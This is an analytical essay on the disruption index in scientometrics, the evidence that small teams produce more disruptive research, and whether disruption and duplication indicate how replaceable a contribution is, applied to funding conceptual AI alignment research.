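# Small teams, disruptive research and how replaceable a contribution is

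## Disruption, duplication and replaceability

The replaceability of a piece of research is how soon, and how well, other people would have done it if its authors had not. It matters when choosing what to work on or fund, because a project's benefit is the difference between the world with it and the world without it. If a rival group would have published the same result six months later, the benefit is having it six months sooner, which is much less than if nobody else would have found it for thirty years. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy asks whether someone else would have found relativity if Einstein had died in childhood, and how quickly.

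Nobody can rerun history to see whether someone else would have made the same contribution, so people look for observable signs. Two possible signs come from the quantitative study of science, which relies mostly on publication and citation records. One is duplication, which occurs when independent teams reach the same result. The other is disruption, which occurs when later researchers cite a paper in place of the work it built on. Some studies also link disruption to team size. If disruption were reliably linked to both team size and replaceability, a funder could learn something about how replaceable a paper is by counting its authors.

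### Telling the concepts apart

Novelty concerns what a paper draws on. Researchers often measure it by looking for unusual combinations in the reference list, such as two journals that authors seldom cite together. A novel paper need not change anything. In *Innovation by Displacement*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) imagine a "microwave TV". The combination is new, but nobody would replace their microwave or television with it. Similarly, a paper can combine two distant literatures without anyone using it.

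Work is disruptive when later researchers cite it instead of its predecessors, and developmental when they cite it along with them. The usual score, the disruption index, runs from −1 for wholly developmental work to +1 for wholly disruptive work. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Lingfei Wu, who helped bring the measure from patents to science, compares a disruptive paper to the moon hiding the sun in an eclipse.

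Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers shows that a paper can be disruptive even if its reference list looks conventional. Li and colleagues found that its seven references were ones any young logician of the time would have cited: Gödel, two papers by Church, one by Kleene and three textbooks. Yet the paper rebuilt its subject around machines and procedures instead of axioms. In *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, Leibel and Bornmann (2023) report the view that novelty may be necessary for disruption but is not sufficient. Turing's reference list casts doubt on whether novelty is necessary, at least if it means an unusual mix of sources.

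Citation impact is the number of later works that cite a paper, whatever else they cite. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), the preprint of a study that *Nature* published in 2019, Wu, Wang and Evans compare two famous physics papers with similar citation counts. One proposed self-organised criticality, a model of how complex systems drift towards a state in which a small event can set off a large one. Most papers that cite it don't cite its references. The other reported Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that appears close to absolute zero, in a gas of sodium atoms. Papers that cite it nearly always cite its references too.

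Developmental work can be a major contribution. The sodium experiment earned Wolfgang Ketterle a share of the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics. It followed a demonstration in rubidium and produced a condensate more than a hundred times larger, which helped to show that experimenters could work with the phenomenon. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, use the same case to argue that development matters no less than disruption.

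A much-cited review article can count as disruptive without reporting anything new or overturning any idea, because some later authors may cite it instead of the original papers. Li and colleagues mention earlier work by McMahan and McFarland that found reviews suppressing citations in this way. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) objects more generally that even a perfect score might reflect only a change in bibliographies. Leibel and Bornmann add that the literature has never settled on a precise definition of disruption. It is therefore safest to read "disruptive" as a statement about who cites whom, and a claim that a paper displaced ideas needs separate evidence.

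Duplication occurs when two or more teams independently reach the same result. Such a result is called a multiple discovery, and each paper that reports it is a twin. The study of multiple discoveries goes back to 1922, when the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions with more than one independent inventor. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Robert Merton (1961) extended this into the hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

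Different researchers can reach the same disruptive result independently. In the same year as Turing, Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result by another route, a formal system called the lambda calculus. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) pair that case with the double helix of DNA, which they say Watson and Crick and also Franklin and Gosling proposed independently in 1953. The DNA case is a weaker example because Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray data. The Church and Turing case also shows why replaceability includes how well others would have made the same contribution, as well as how soon. Without Turing, logicians would have had the theorem just as soon, but they might have waited longer for the picture of a simple universal machine, which is the part that computer science adopted.

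A routine result can be irreplaceable in the strict sense, because nobody else would ever have produced it. The nesting dates of one common bird in one valley in one year are an example, and they are close to worthless to anyone outside the valley. Replaceability is therefore a poor measure of a project's importance unless one multiplies it by the value of the result.

A rough calculation makes the point. Let a result be worth *v* a year for *H* years, and suppose that without its authors a substitute would have arrived *T* years later and been a fraction *q* as good. The authors then added *v*[*T* + (1 − *q*)(*H* − *T*)]. Take an important result worth 1 unit a year for twenty years. If an equally good substitute was two years away, the authors added 2 units. If the substitute would have been only 80 per cent as good, they added 5.6. With no substitute ever coming, they added all 20. The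 bird survey, at a hundredth of a unit a year and with no substitute ever coming, adds 0.2, which is a tenth of what the authors of the important and quickly duplicated result contributed. (A fuller account would also credit the authors with whatever their rivals did with the time they saved.)

Duplication is also an imperfect measure of replaceability because, as Clancy observes, the people most able to repeat a discovery tend to hear of it once it is public and turn to something else. Recorded twin discoveries therefore mostly come from people who were working on the same thing at nearly the same time, and leave out anyone who would have started five years later.

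### An argument in four premises

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems, including those that may become more capable than their supervisors, pursue the aims people intend. Much of the research is experimental, with researchers training or modifying a model and measuring how its behaviour changes. Conceptual alignment research instead defines problems and concepts and develops theory. It includes arguments about how training could give a system unintended goals, and attempts to define properties such as corrigibility. A system is corrigible if it does not resist its operators' efforts to correct it or switch it off. Conceptual work needs little equipment, and many of its publications have one to five authors.

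Someone deciding whether to enter or fund this branch might reason as follows:

1. Small teams produce more disruptive work than large teams do.
2. Other researchers duplicate disruptive work less often than they duplicate other work.
3. Work that others rarely duplicate is less replaceable.
4. Conceptual alignment research is disruptive work by small teams.

If all four premises are true, conceptual alignment research should be harder to replace than most research, and if a capable person stays out of it, others will be slow to do the work that person would have done. The fourth premise contains two claims. The premise about team size is needed only if the disruptiveness of conceptual alignment research cannot be shown directly and has to be inferred from the number of authors.

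Wu and colleagues claim that small teams produce more disruptive research, while Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue the reverse. Supporting the small-team claim requires comparing disruption scores for papers by teams of many sizes within the same field and period, because team sizes and citing habits vary between fields and over time. The score must also not respond to some other trait that differs between small and large teams, such as the length of their reference lists. A correlation between team size and disruption is enough for a guess about existing papers, but funding advice requires more. James Evans, who co-wrote the original study, told the University of Chicago that funders should behave like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank and back many small, largely disconnected efforts. For that advice to work, small size has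 to cause disruption, or at least the new small teams have to resemble those that formed without the funder's encouragement.

Disruptive work might have few twins, because a team that departs from what everyone else is doing should have less company. It might also have more twins than other work, because displacing a dominant idea means working on the problem that idea addresses, and many people tend to be looking at that problem already, as Church and Turing both were. Only data can settle the question, and the data would have to identify twins by some means other than the disruption index, or the test is circular. Even then, duplicated papers could look less disruptive for reasons unrelated to their content. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that when one twin cites the other, the index treats later papers that cite both as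 if they were building on older work, which lowers the citing twin's score.

Rare duplication does not necessarily imply low replaceability, though the inference looks almost true by definition. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, gave two conditions under which a discovery becomes virtually inevitable: the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated, and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. A discovery may have no duplicate because nobody else had the knowledge, because nobody else cared, or because a second team was a year behind and stopped when it read the first team's paper. To tell these explanations apart, we need cases in which a discovery existed but others could not learn of it. *Classics in Historiography of Science* retells one of Merton's examples, in which much of what the chemist and physicist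 Henry Cavendish found stayed unknown after his death, and other scientists made the same discoveries again. A single case proves little, and people notice rediscoveries far more readily than discoveries that were never repeated. Good evidence would also include how many hidden results nobody found again, and how long it took to rediscover the others.

For alignment, the test would start from a defined body of conceptual papers rather than a handful of famous ones. Counting their authors is simple, but scoring their disruptiveness is harder because much of the work appears on blogs and forums that citation databases cover badly. Expert judgement might have to replace the index. It is also unclear what small size means in a field where nearly everyone works in small groups. A pattern across all of science could come from the difference between theorists and big laboratories, in which case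 it would not show which of two alignment papers, each with three authors, is harder to replace.

Even if every premise were true on average, the conclusion could be very weak. Suppose, for illustration, that small team size correlates with disruption, disruption with rarity of duplication, and rarity of duplication with difficulty of replacement, each at 0.3. Correlations of that size are respectable in social science. If the relations are linear and each quantity is directly related only to its neighbours in the chain, the correlation between small team size and difficulty of replacement is the product of the three, 0.027. Team size would then account for less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in replaceability. With correlations of 0.5 at every step, it would account for about 1.6 per cent.

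That calculation assumes that the first variable is related to the third only through the second. Without that assumption, even the sign of the correlation between the first and third is uncertain. If A correlates with B at 0.3 and B with C at 0.3, the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere from −0.82 to +1. Two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only when their squares add up to more than one, so two equal correlations must each exceed about 0.71.

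## How the disruption index works

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index, originally for patents, in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change* (2017). The calculation uses only citation records, so nobody has to read a paper to score it.

To score a focal paper, a researcher collects every later paper that cites it, its references or both. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues (2026), in *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, sort these later papers into three counts:

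- NF is the number that cite the focal paper and none of its references.
- NB is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- NR is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper.

The index is the difference between NF and NB, divided by the total:

D = (NF − NB) / (NF + NB + NR)

Suppose six later papers cite the focal paper but none of its references, two cite the focal paper and at least one of its references, and two cite only its references. Then D = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4. The table compares this example with other cases. Its last column gives the score from a common variant that leaves out NR.

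| Case | NF | NB | NR | D | Without NR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Every later paper cites only the focal paper | 10 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Every later paper cites both | 0 | 10 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Later papers split evenly | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The references are very widely cited | 6 | 2 | 992 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| One citation, and nobody cites the references again | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

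A score near zero is hard to interpret. Later authors may have split evenly between citing the focal paper alone and citing it with its references. Or so many papers may cite only the references that the difference between NF and NB hardly affects the score. A paper that nobody cites scores exactly zero if later papers cite its references.

The index also doesn't measure scale. Counts of 60, 20 and 20 give 0.4, just as 6, 2 and 2 do, and a single citation can give a paper the maximum score of +1. Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* about patents and papers that score highly even though they have received little attention in their fields.

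### Variants of the index

A later paper may share one famous reference with the focal paper without building on the same line of work. The DI5 variant therefore counts a later paper in NB only if it cites at least five of the focal paper's references. In the example, if one of the two NB papers cites five of the references and the other cites one, the second paper drops out of the calculation and the score rises to 5/9, or about 0.56. The threshold can be any number, and *Synergy, not size* (2025) gives the general formula. One drawback is that a focal paper with fewer than five references can never score below zero, because no later paper can meet the threshold.

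Leaving out NR gives (NF − NB) / (NF + NB), which prevents widely cited references from dominating the score. But it also removes information about displacement. If eight papers cite the focal paper and 992 others cite only its predecessors, the predecessors are still in use, but this variant gives the same 0.5 as before.

Many studies count only the citations that arrive within a fixed number of years, often five. Otherwise, a paper from 1950 would have had decades longer than a paper from 2010 to collect citations, which would make their scores hard to compare. However, a fixed window misses slow recognition. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, advise against five-year windows because scores can take ten years or more to settle, especially for disruptive papers.

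Funk and Owen-Smith also proposed multiplying the score by the number of citations, so that a widely used paper counts for more than an obscure one. Ashouri and colleagues point out that this can make a paper with a score close to zero look extremely disruptive. A paper with a score of 0.01 and 10,000 citations gets 100, while one with a score of 0.9 and 50 citations gets 45.

### How one reference can dominate the score

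Suppose the focal paper in the example had also cited a standard textbook, and that 990 later papers cite the textbook but not the focal paper. NR rises from 2 to 992, and D falls from 0.4 to 0.004. Now suppose that three of the six papers in NF also cite the textbook. They move to NB, and the score becomes (3 − 5) / 1,000 = −0.002. One extra reference has changed the paper's score from very disruptive to slightly developmental, although later researchers used its ideas in exactly the same way.

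This happens with real papers too. In a literature review, Leibel and Bornmann describe a study of "sleeping beauties", papers that go unrecognised for years. The study's score changes significantly if one highly cited paper is removed from its reference list. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues warn that authors could raise their scores by not citing their important sources. One response is to score the focal paper against one reference at a time and average the results.

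Lin and colleagues don't see the influence of a single reference as a fault. They argue that D measures how far a paper displaces its most cited reference, and they start by rewriting the formula as

D = *d* / (1 + *R*)

Here *d* is the score without NR, and *R* is NR divided by the focal paper's own citations, NF + NB. The algebra so far is exact. In the original example, *d* is 0.5 and *R* is 0.25, so D is again 0.5/1.25 = 0.4.

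Lin and colleagues estimate NR as about 2.5 times the citations of the most cited reference, because in a random sample of 1,000 papers that reference received on average 40 per cent of all citations to the reference list. If *b* is the most cited reference's citations divided by the focal paper's, then D is roughly *d* / (1 + 2.5*b*). As a further approximation, they drop the 2.5 and use *d* / (1 + *b*).

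For most papers the missing 2.5 hardly matters. Among 22 million papers with at least ten citations, the median *b* was 119, so both versions give a score very close to zero. It matters more for the rare papers that rival their most cited reference. If *d* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, the shorter formula gives 0.25 and the longer one gives 0.14. (The right multiplier is probably somewhere in between, because a later paper that cites several of the references counts only once in NR.)

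The rewritten formula explains why scores cluster tightly around zero. Only about 1 per cent of those 22 million papers had more citations than their most cited reference. In a larger set of 42 million articles, 62 per cent had a score of zero or below, and the median was about −0.0001. The example's score of 0.4 would put a real paper in the top 1 per cent.

I think the claim about the most cited reference correctly explains why scores are small, but I am less sure it explains why they are positive or negative. A score's sign depends on whether NF is larger than NB, and a later paper counts towards NB if it cites *any* of the references. On average, 60 per cent of the citations to a reference list go to references other than the most cited one.

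In Lin and colleagues' case studies, Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96. Its most cited reference is Pauling and Corey's mistaken triple-helix model, which it replaced. Turing's paper scores 0.71 against Gödel's incompleteness paper. In both cases, the newer work gave a different answer to an older question, or at least reframed it.

Their large-scale test is weaker. Of 49,077 papers with more than 100 citations and a score above 0.2, 52 per cent shared a field with their most cited reference, compared with 1.4 per cent if fields were matched at random. But researchers mostly cite work in their own field, whether or not they displace it. A more informative comparison would be how often developmental papers share a field with their most cited reference.

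### Missing references and the decline in disruption

If a database has no references on record for a paper, NB and NR are both zero, and one later citation is enough for a score of +1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that this problem produced one of the best-known findings based on the index, a steep fall in average scores since the Second World War. Park, Leahey and Funk had reported the fall in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) quotes Park and colleagues' view that changes in citation practices were unlikely to be the cause.

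Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers with a score of exactly +1 among the 22.5 million in the original study's main dataset. A bug in some plotting software had left these papers off the published histograms, but they were still in the averages. Removing them made the decline for papers almost disappear and substantially reduced the decline for patents. They then checked the original documents for 100 papers that had a score of +1 and no recorded references, and found that 93 did have references.

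Papers that score +1 make up 4.3 per cent of the dataset, so they add 0.043 to the average score. Park and colleagues give an average of 0.040. If both figures cover the same papers, the other papers must average slightly less than zero.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the decline remains after accounting for papers with no references. Using their critics' statistical model, which includes an indicator for such papers, they found that the predicted score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They also found a fall of 15.5 percentile points after excluding such papers from SciSciNet, the open database Holst and colleagues used for much of their analysis.

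The fall in percentile points makes the decline look bigger than it is, because scores are so bunched together that a tiny change can move a paper past many others. The fall of 0.082 is large, but it comes from a model that also adjusts for changing citation practices, so it isn't directly comparable with the nearly flat line that Holst and colleagues get by removing papers from the raw average. Removing every paper at +1 may also exclude some that have references and deserve their score.

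Park and colleagues are right to question the quality of SciSciNet. By their count, 20 per cent of the records they could match were editorials, obituaries, book reviews and other items that weren't research, and simple title searches also found Dr. Seuss books. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, the subscription database used in the original study, and 45 of those had their references recorded properly there. The sample is therefore poor evidence about how many of the 972,161 papers in Web of Science have missing references.

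The two groups also disagree about a test that shuffles citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same. Holst and colleagues found that the average score fell in the shuffled networks almost exactly as it did in the real one. Park and colleagues reply that the scores should fall similarly because shuffling largely preserves NR. When they left NR out, the average score stayed flat in the shuffled networks but still fell in the real one.

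This reply is weaker than it looks. In a randomly shuffled network of millions of papers, hardly any later paper would cite both the focal paper and one of its references. The score without NR would therefore stay close to +1 however long reference lists became, so a flat score in the shuffled network doesn't rule out longer lists as a cause of the real decline.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli make another objection, centred on longer reference lists, in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024). Citation inflation is the growth in the number of papers and in the number of references per paper. If the literature merely doubled in size, NF, NB and NR might all double, leaving the score unchanged. But a longer reference list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which raises NB and NR. If NR in the example rose from 2 to 20 for this reason, D would fall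 from 0.4 to 0.14. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* (2026) reports that Petersen and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

Lin and colleagues respond that reference-list length has no effect on D once *d* and *b* are held constant. That is nearly true by definition, because on their account *d* and *b* more or less determine D. A longer list could still lower the score by changing *d* and *b*. The evidence on length is mixed. Leibel and Bornmann's overview describes an analysis of five disciplines in which scores fell as the number of references increased to about ten, then rose beyond that.

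*Nature* published the criticism and a reply together in August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". But VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, still announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. The Economist reports that Funk also disputes how the critics reconstructed the Web of Science data, which outsiders can't easily check because the database is closed. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, cite the dispute as a reason for more open methods in research on science.

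I think that missing references inflated the scores of older papers, and that nobody has yet established how much of the measured decline remains after correcting for this. The decline is therefore weak evidence that science is producing fewer breakthroughs.

### Do scores match researchers' judgements?

Even with perfect data, the index might not identify important work. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues tested this by comparing scores with researchers' opinions of their own papers. They used a survey sent to 1,250 scientists at Norwegian institutions in January 2022, of whom 592 replied. Each respondent assessed three of their own papers from 2015 to 2018: one highly cited, one moderately cited and one less cited. They rated qualities such as importance and novelty, and said whether they considered the paper "groundbreaking research", a term deliberately left undefined.

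The final sample contained 1,214 papers by 459 authors, who called 327 of the papers groundbreaking. The analysis compared papers by the same author, so that authors who rated their own work generously would not distort the result. It also adjusted for year, discipline, type of contribution and number of references. The table shows how much higher or lower groundbreaking papers scored than other papers, with scores multiplied by 100 and standard errors in brackets.

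| Sample | Papers | D | DI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1,214 | −0.26 (0.13) | +0.16 (0.14) |
| Papers with the best citation data | 416 | −0.53 (0.16) | −0.13 (0.07) |

In the main analysis, groundbreaking papers scored 0.0026 *lower* on D, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The negative difference was statistically significant in both samples, but the difference for DI5 was not significant in either. Leaving out NR did not improve the results.

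The index may still measure displacement despite this result. Authors mostly used "groundbreaking" for papers they thought both novel and important, and a paper can be both without replacing anything. They applied the label to 27 per cent of the sample, which seems generous. The study also used a five-year citation window, which Lin and colleagues consider too short. But the result does suggest that D is a poor tool for finding important work among ordinary papers.

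A survey that Lin and colleagues reanalysed gives a more favourable result. Twenty scholars nominated disruptive and developmental papers in their fields, after receiving definitions and an example of each. The disruptive nominees scored an average of 0.21 and the developmental ones −0.011. A randomly chosen disruptive nominee would score higher than a randomly chosen developmental one about 83 per cent of the time.

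These findings are compatible because an index can separate papers at the extremes and still be useless for ranking those in the middle. The scholars named well-known papers at the two extremes, while the Norwegian researchers assessed a range of their own recent papers, half of which scored between −0.005 and 0.

Important work may also rarely be disruptive. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues draw on a typology by Wuestman, Hoekman and Frenken (2020), who examined 335 articles connected with *Science*'s "Breakthrough of the Year". The typology classifies breakthroughs by whether a question or an object of study drove them, whether that question or object was already known, and whether the results agreed with earlier literature. About 77 per cent pursued a known question and gave results in line with existing theory. Only 11 per cent challenged earlier literature.

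A paper can displace earlier work in citations without contradicting it. The 1985 paper on buckminsterfullerene, a cage of sixty carbon atoms, scores 0.80 in Lin and colleagues' data, although its main contribution was a new molecule rather than a refutation. The index would miss most breakthroughs if disruptive ones came mainly from that 11 per cent, but the figure is better evidence that breakthroughs rarely overturn established ideas than that they rarely get high scores.

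### What can be inferred from a high score

If the records are complete, a high score means that a large share of the later papers in the calculation cite the focal paper and none of its references. For a score of 0.4, that share is at least 40 per cent. It is reasonable to infer that many later authors found the paper usable without its sources.

The blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes work by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who argue that high scores in the social sciences usually reflect relabelled ideas, missing citations or subfields that ignore one another. Lin and colleagues defend a more favourable explanation for Watts and Strogatz's 1998 paper on small-world networks, which scores 0.53 and displaced a 1967 paper by Stanley Milgram. Experts they interviewed credited the 1998 paper with a new mathematical framework that extended the idea beyond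 social networks.

A high score is also not enough to show that a work is important or novel. Ashouri and colleagues compared ordinary patents with those of inventors in the US National Inventor Hall of Fame. They found that the Hall of Fame patents tended to combine impact, novelty and disruptiveness, and that strength in one did not make up for weakness in another. The score does not measure how replaceable the authors were, either.

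The index doesn't need to be as accurate for comparing large groups of papers as for judging a single paper, because errors unrelated to team size mostly cancel out over a million papers. But missing references are correlated with team size, because older papers are more likely to have them and also tend to have fewer authors. A study that mixed papers from different decades could therefore find that small teams were more disruptive even if team size made no difference.

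## The finding that small teams disrupt and large teams develop

A 2019 *Nature* study by Wu and colleagues is the main evidence that small teams produce more disruptive work. It covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The average number of authors on a paper rose from 2 to 5.5 between those years, so the researchers split their papers by period to avoid mixing decades. In every period, disruption fell as team size increased. The 2017 preprint sets out the methods in detail.

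For patents, the researchers used the citations that applicants supplied. Software projects have no reference lists, so they used records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted project A as citing project B if one of A's main contributors had copied B's code while working on A. The table gives the preprint's counts and the fall in disruption from teams of one to teams of fifty.

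| Dataset | Works collected | Works usable for scoring | Fall from 1 to 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1954–2014 | 42 million | About 28 million with at least one citation | 70% |
| US patents, 1976–2014 | 4.9 million | 1.3 million, all from 2002 or later | 30% |
| GitHub projects, 2011–2014 | 16 million | 26,900 | 50% |

The headline figure of 65 million is the number of works the researchers collected. The disruption results in the preprint are based on about 29 million works, nearly all of them papers, and only the papers go back to 1954. The software result is the weakest of the three because 69 per cent of the scored projects have the maximum score of +1.

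The preprint gives the falls as percentages, but its charts plot percentile ranks, so the figures probably mean that the average paper by fifty people ranks about 70 percentile points below the average paper by one person. The difference in raw scores is tiny. Among papers by 88,863 scholars with Google Scholar profiles, each extra team member was associated with a fall of 0.00027, so ten extra members would correspond to a fall of 0.0027 on a scale from −1 to +1.

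Teams of fifty are rare, and about 98 per cent of the non-review articles have ten authors or fewer. But John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, pointed out to The Conversation that the pattern doesn't depend on giant collaborations. Disruption already falls as teams grow from one author to ten.

A solo author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Teams of ten were 50 per cent more likely to produce a highly cited paper, but very unlikely to produce a highly disruptive one.

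These results are averages and don't imply that most small-team papers are disruptive. If teams of five reached the top 5 per cent for disruption at the average rate, only 8.6 per cent of solo papers would reach it. A score of zero is at the 70th percentile in the preprint, so a paper can rank above most others without being disruptive.

The difference in disruption between small and large teams grows with the number of citations. Among the most cited papers, those by small teams are the most disruptive and those by large teams the most developmental. Some of this growth probably comes from how the score is calculated, because papers with few citations tend to score close to zero whoever wrote them, while heavily cited papers can score further from zero in either direction.

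The patent result depends on whose citations one counts. Patent examiners add their own citations, and in a comparison for 2009, disruption rose with team size when the researchers used examiners' citations and fell when they used applicants'. They preferred applicants' citations because examiners tend to list competing technologies rather than those an invention built on. That choice is reasonable for tracing an invention's sources but less obviously right for measuring displacement, since a new technology might displace its competitors.

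### What remains after the controls

Small and large teams often do different kinds of work. A review article usually has a few authors, while a particle-physics experiment may need hundreds. Wu and colleagues used several controls to find out how much of the pattern comes from such differences.

They first compared papers within fields and journals. Larger teams produced less disruptive work in 90 per cent of disciplines and in 86 per cent of the journals they studied. The consistent exceptions included engineering and computer science, where researchers publish much of their work in conference proceedings, which the data left out. The finding is therefore least secure in the fields closest to AI research.

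The result also held when the researchers excluded reviews, although they removed only journals with "review" in the name, so reviews in other journals stayed in. Among the review articles they could identify, those with several authors were less disruptive than those with few.

Their most informative control compares each scientist's papers with that scientist's other papers. If bold scientists liked to work alone and cautious ones preferred large groups, solo papers would be more disruptive on average even without any scientist's work changing with team size. To remove such differences between scientists, the researchers subtracted each scientist's average disruption and average team size before measuring the relationship. The slope shrank from −0.00027 to −0.00018 per team member, so about two thirds of it remained.

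They then added a control for topic. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of 100 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects had similar lists. With both controls the slope was −0.00017, or 63 per cent of the original.

Two thirds of the slope relating disruption to team size remains after the controls are added. The preprint's supplement describes this as two thirds of the variation in disruption, which is a different and much stronger claim. The slope can remain after every control even if team size explains very little about why one paper scores higher than another. A paper's topic probably explains much more, since adding the topic variables improved the model's fit by an order of magnitude.

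A scientist can also do very different projects in different teams. A physicist might write a speculative theory paper alone and then join forty colleagues to measure a known quantity more precisely. Both papers could be about the same particle and share much of their vocabulary, so the controls for author and topic would treat them as comparable. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their topic control may miss such differences. The two thirds is therefore best read as an upper limit on what team size itself contributes, at least as far as these controls are concerned.

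The preprint did not control for the number of references, and larger teams tend to cite more. Huang and Xie argue that the small-team advantage comes largely from this omission, while Lin and colleagues maintain that large teams do more developmental work even among papers with equally long reference lists.

### Older sources and later recognition

Wu and colleagues found that solo authors and small teams also drew on older and less popular work than large teams did, judging by the average age of each paper's references and how often other papers had cited them. Each additional team member shifted the references towards recent, highly cited papers. The same pattern appeared for patents and software.

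The difference in age is modest. For papers published in 2010, the researchers' fitted curve implies that the references of a ten-author paper are about 15 per cent younger than those of a single-author paper. Popularity differs more. According to a similar curve for references that were five years old, the average number of citations to a reference more than doubles between one author and ten. (That curve is very sensitive to small errors, so the exact ratio means little.)

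On his project page, *Small Teams Disrupt*, Wu treats this difference in search as the main cause of the difference in disruption. He recalls predicting it from his picture of a paper eclipsing its sources, since an obscure source is easier to eclipse than a famous one. By the same reasoning, the two findings aren't fully independent, because a popular reference can pull a paper's score down to zero or below, as in the earlier textbook example. A team that cites obscure work can therefore score higher than one that cites famous work, even if both papers contribute equally.

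A small team working from sources that few others read may also have fewer rivals pursuing the same result, although reference lists alone can't show that.

Recognition comes later for small teams. The preprint uses a "sleeping beauty" index, which is high when a paper attracts little notice for years and then a burst of citations. The average index was four times as high for teams of one or two as for teams of ten. Some of the difference could come from large teams choosing popular recent topics, because many researchers are already studying those topics and can use a new result at once.

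Five years after publication, disruptive papers were less likely than developmental papers to be in the top 1 per cent for citations, and more likely to have only one citation. After twenty years or more, they were more likely to be among the most cited, but their higher risk of having only one citation took about forty years to disappear.

The delay also affects measurements of disruption. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, report that counting only the first five years of citations can make larger teams look more disruptive, and that small teams need a decade or more for their contributions to show. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 preprint, which found that disruption fell with team size even over five years.

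Wu and colleagues also describe a "ripple effect", in which large teams take up the successes of small ones. They followed 2,640 highly cited papers that had three or fewer authors and were recognised late, and found that the share of their citations coming from larger teams rose steadily. But teams were growing throughout science. Papers with three or fewer authors fell from 91 per cent of the total in 1954 to 37 per cent in 2014, so the share of citations from larger teams would have risen for almost any older paper.

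### Disruption and unusual combinations

In the preprint, unusual combinations of journals became more common as teams grew to about eight people, then declined sharply. At twenty members, novelty on this measure was a third of the level for solo authors. Disruption, by contrast, fell from the second author onwards. James Evans told the University of Chicago that small teams "do weird stuff", but if weird means combining sources that seldom appear together, the preprint's novelty results point to medium-sized teams.

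*Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) started from 49 million journal articles and analysed the 41 million published since 1965. For each pair of journals in a paper's reference list, it compared how often papers cite the two together with how often they would if references were shuffled at random. A paper scored high on "atypicality" if its most unusual pairs were cited together far less often than random shuffling would produce.

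Atypicality and disruption were negatively correlated across fields, periods and team sizes. Papers that combined distant sources tended to develop existing work. Li and colleagues explain this by "functional equivalence", the idea that a new idea can replace an old one only if it does the same job. One of their examples is Barabási and Albert's 1999 model of networks, which replaced an older model of random networks because it explained why a few nodes have a huge number of connections. Its references were mostly conventional physics papers.

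They also compared the preprint and published versions of 3,382 articles, which had separate citation histories. When the references became more atypical between versions, disruption tended to fall. Both versions have the same authors and basic project, so the comparison rules out many other explanations. But revision can also lengthen a reference list (one grew from 18 references to 33), and a longer list may lower the score by itself.

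Given this negative correlation, the high disruption scores of small teams aren't evidence that they combine sources in unusual ways. Disruption also varies with the kind of contribution. Li and colleagues found that papers presenting methods were more disruptive on average than papers presenting theories, and in a later version of the study they describe theories as often novel but rarely disruptive. A theoretical paper by two authors therefore has a small team, which is associated with high disruption, but makes a kind of contribution associated with low disruption.

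### Why small teams might disrupt more

Walsh's explanation is that a small team loses less when a project fails, because it has spent less money and put fewer careers at risk, so its members are freer to try something unlikely to work. Evans adds, in Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist* (2019), that small teams can't compete with large ones at building on established results, which gives them more reason to look elsewhere. The citation records fit this account, since disruptive papers run a higher risk of early neglect and have a better chance of eventual success, though they would carry that risk whatever had led their authors to write them.

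*Unpacking the Essential Tension of Knowledge Recombination* (2023) argues that larger teams find it harder to agree on a research question because they have more opinions, which pushes them towards traditional work. Evans thinks they settle on whatever everyone already knows, which is usually a recent success. This would explain why larger teams cite more popular papers. It doesn't explain why unusual combinations become more common as teams grow to about eight members, even though agreement should already be getting harder.

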